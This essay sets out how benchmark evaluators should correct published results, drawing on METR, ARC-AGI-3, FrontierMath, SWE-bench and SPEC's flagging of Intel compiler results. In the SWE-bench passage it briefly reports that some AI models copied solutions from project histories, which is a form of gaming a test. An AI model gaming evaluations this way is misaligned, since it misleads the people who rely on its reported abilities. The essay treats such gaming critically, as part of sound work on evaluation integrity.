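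METR's note also shows why an evaluator has to distinguish a mistake from a debatable choice. About 15% of the tasks are public. If METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon would fall by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger change than the correction made. Leaving them out would be reasonable, because a model may have trained on public tasks. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that account for most of the gap. METR kept the higher figure and published the lower one as an alternative. Readers can then see how much the choice affects the result, and METR doesn't have to announce a correction whenever somebody prefers another method.

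An evaluator that knows its result is unstable can say so from the start. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and cautioned that they were not robust. Anyone who repeats one of the three should say which it is and mention the other two.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which in effect retired the top end of the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the other 26.

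### ARC Prize's new scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out alone. A system earns points by finishing levels in few moves. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation compared each system with the second-best of about ten people who had tried the same game, according to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It divided that person's number of moves by the system's and squared the result. If the person needed 10 moves and the system 100, the system scored (10/100)², or 1%, for the level.

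On 14 April the foundation began comparing systems with the median person instead of the second-best. If the median person needed 20 moves on that level, the same 100 moves would now earn (20/100)², or 4%. The foundation also raised the maximum score for one level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would lower an otherwise excellent score by less.

ARC Prize found the problem in the nearly one million scorecards that people had submitted for its public games, according to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. Because the second-best person was the standard, a score could depend partly on luck.

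Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had led the March table with 0.37%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 0.26% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 0.25%. A new baseline can change this order because it raises scores more on some levels than on others. A level's score quadruples if the median person needs twice as many moves as the second-best, but rises by only about a fifth if the median person needs 10% more. A system therefore gains most if it earned its points on levels where typical players needed many more moves than the best ones.

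ARC Prize's announcement called the effect a "marginal increase" of 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI systems. Half a point is marginal for someone who scores 90%, but it would have tripled Opus 4.6's March score. The announcement gave no new scores for individual systems, so readers couldn't tell from it whether the ranking had changed, though a lead of 0.11 points between systems that failed nearly everything had never meant much.

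ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) documents the change to the rule itself better. It gives the date and shows the old baseline and cap beside the new ones. It also lists new version codes for 15 of the games but gives no reasons for those changes.

The March scores were correct under the rule then in force. The April change was therefore closer to a new edition of the test than to a correction, and with a label such as "scoring rule 2", readers would have known not to compare scores from before and after the change. In July 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report from the launch, still gave Gemini's score as 0.37%. The report was accurate when it appeared, but someone who found it in July could not have learned from it that the foundation now scored the test differently.

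### FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Other evaluators have had to correct the test items themselves. Epoch AI once had experts review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time, and they found that about one in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In a notice dated 11 May on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems. The notice served as an expression of concern, since readers learned of the problem a month before Epoch AI knew its exact size.

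The corrected version came out on 12 June. It repaired 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That is 147 of the original 350, or 42%, about eight times the rate the earlier sample had suggested. The experts had either missed most of the errors or been looking for a different kind.

Epoch AI labeled the corrected set v2 and kept v1 available. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores presumably rose because some systems' correct answers had counted as wrong under the old answer key. Epoch AI recalculated scores for only a selection of notable models. If an older model has only a v1 score, readers can't compare it with a newer model's v2 score to measure progress.

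SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 bugs from real software projects, checking each fix with the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, advised other developers to stop too, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

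*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the recommendation the day after it was made. About five months later, in July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, reporting in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken too. Someone who had audited the whole test reported on the LessWrong page that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, partly because some demanded the exact names the original programmers had used. This person had told the test's maintainers about the problem and received no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

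OpenAI doesn't run either test, so it could withdraw only its endorsement. Other developers could keep publishing scores, and old scores remained in use. OpenAI also competes on these tests, so a rival might suspect it of dropping a test that no longer made its models look good. The audits answer that suspicion well if outsiders can see which tasks OpenAI rejected and check its reasons. The episode also shows the risk of naming a replacement too early, since OpenAI might have avoided the second withdrawal by auditing SWE-bench Pro in February.

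### A note on 2,600 Intel results

The largest of these corrections involved computer processors. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes scores for how fast machines run a fixed collection of programs. A machine's score depends partly on its *compiler*, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one of these programs to make it run faster. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that SPEC made the finding in an internal audit and that ordinary users were unlikely to see the same gain.

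SPEC added a note to every affected result. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave an early count, and the site's follow-up, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, raised it to more than 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put it above 2,600. The word "invalidates" is fair in that SPEC no longer accepted the method, but the results stayed online with their original scores and an explanation of the fault.

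A buyer can't work out from the note how much to take off the score. The overall score for this group of tests is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if the compiler made one of them 20% faster, the overall score would be too high by a factor of 1.2^(1/10), or about 1.8%. A buyer could ignore that error when comparing two servers 30% apart, but not when they are 1% apart. Correcting the scores would have meant retesting a vast number of machines, some of them years old. Marking all the results at once, as SPEC did, is sensible when a single fault affects thousands of them. An AI evaluator can usually correct its results more easily, by regrading stored answers without running the systems again.

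### How ten bad items can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A scores 62 on a 100-item test and system B scores 60. Ten items then turn out to have wrong answer keys. The evaluator had credited A with eight of them and B with four. On the remaining 90 items, A has 54 right (60.0%) and B has 56 (62.2%), so B now leads.

The result also depends on who searches for the defective items. A's developer has a reason to check the two that A failed, and B's developer has a reason to check the six that B failed. If A and B did not fail any of the same defective items, the scores are as follows.

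| Items removed | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 60.0% | A |
| The two that A failed | 63.3% | 59.2% | A |
| The six that B failed | 59.6% | 63.8% | B |
| All ten | 60.0% | 62.2% | B |

Every removal in the table is justified, because each item was defective. But acting only on complaints from A's developer would double A's lead, and acting only on those from B's developer would nearly double B's. When a complaint is valid, the evaluator therefore has to search the whole test for other defects. FrontierMath needed such a search more than most tests, because OpenAI was the only developer that could check most of the problems and solutions.

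Neither ranking deserves much confidence. If the two systems succeed and fail independently, chance typically moves the gap between them by about seven points on a test this size. The evaluator should publish both corrected scores and explain that the test can't show which system is better, rather than replace "A leads" with "B leads".

The evaluator could also repair the ten items instead of dropping them. A would then have to get three more of the repaired items right than B to regain the lead. The evaluator should choose between the two methods before seeing how the choice affects the ranking, or publish the scores under both.

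### A procedure for corrections

An evaluator can adopt most of what worked in these cases at little cost:

1. Give every result a permanent page and a version number. Change the number whenever the items, the data or the scoring rule changes, even if the test keeps its name.
2. When a specific and credible complaint arrives, record the date. If a few days of checking don't settle it, mark the result as in doubt.
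3. Look for the same fault in every item and every system.
4. Publish the new value beside the old one, with the date, the reason, the person who found the error and any change in the ranking.
5. Notify every named party in the comparison, including those whose own scores didn't change.
6. Notify those who reuse the figure, such as other rankings, journalists who asked for it and customers who signed up for notices.

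For Larkspur, the entry could read: "Version 1.1, 9 June. We have corrected the failure rate from 17% to 12%. The automated grader had counted five refusals as failures because they restated the request. Another evaluator found the error, and we have rechecked all 100 answers. Larkspur now has fewer failures than the rival system, which had 13, but the difference is within the margin of error."

A correction that lowers a company's score is in effect a new finding against it, so the company should first get a short period to check the facts. The warning can stay in place during the check, so the company gains little by stalling. A correction that only raises a score doesn't need this wait unless it pushes a competitor down the ranking, in which case the competitor should get the same period to check the change.

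The sixth step is the easiest to neglect. An evaluator can't make a newspaper update an old article, but it can publish the correction wherever it announced the original, the standard US product-safety law sets for compulsory retractions. It can also publish its scores as a data file with version numbers, so that sites that automatically copy them receive the change. Correcting quickly also helps. The researchers who tested legal research tools published new results within about two weeks of their first release, while lawyers were still discussing it.

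The evaluator needs its records to do any of this. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* recommends COPE's guidance to editors who handle complaints about older articles whose original data may be gone. AI results become hard to check much sooner, because a developer may withdraw a model within a year or two. The evaluator can still regrade the transcripts if it kept them. Otherwise it may never be able to lift a warning it has placed on a result, and if the doubt concerns the main finding, a retraction would be more honest than leaving the warning in place.

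### Requests to withdraw a sound result

Some companies will ask for a retraction because a result hurts them. The evaluator can ask what error the company alleges and what evidence would show it. A claim that customers misunderstood the score may justify a clearer explanation, and a claim that the product has since improved may justify a dated note or a new test, but neither is a reason to withdraw an accurate result. JAMS similarly advises journal editors not to retract an article merely because people dispute who wrote it, if the editors have no reason to doubt its findings.

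Complaints about settings are harder to resolve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disputed ARC Prize's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. It ran the test itself with its latest API and two additional settings, and claimed that its model then beat Anthropic's Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that developers may not use a setup built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to all their customers. The Decoder read this as conceding that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

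Chollet's distinction is good because customers can benefit from a general setting but not from one designed for a benchmark. But ARC Prize didn't need to replace its score with OpenAI's, since the original correctly described how the model performed under the settings ARC Prize used. It is better for the evaluator itself to rerun the model with the permitted settings and publish the new score beside the first. It should also offer competitors the same opportunity, or the table will compare one company's best configuration with everyone else's default.

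An evaluator can check its fairness by asking whether it would accept the same argument if doing so hurt the company. If it would drop an ambiguous item that OpenAI's model failed, it should also drop one that the model passed. Staff who are negotiating with an affected company for access or money shouldn't make the decision.

An evaluator's embarrassment can affect corrections as much as pressure from a developer can. Companies seldom report errors in their own favour, so the evaluator can pay outsiders to look for errors in either direction, as Epoch AI does with its error bounties. It can also publish how many complaints it received each year and how many led to a change. If nearly all the changes raised scores, readers would have reason to suspect that the remaining errors favour the companies.
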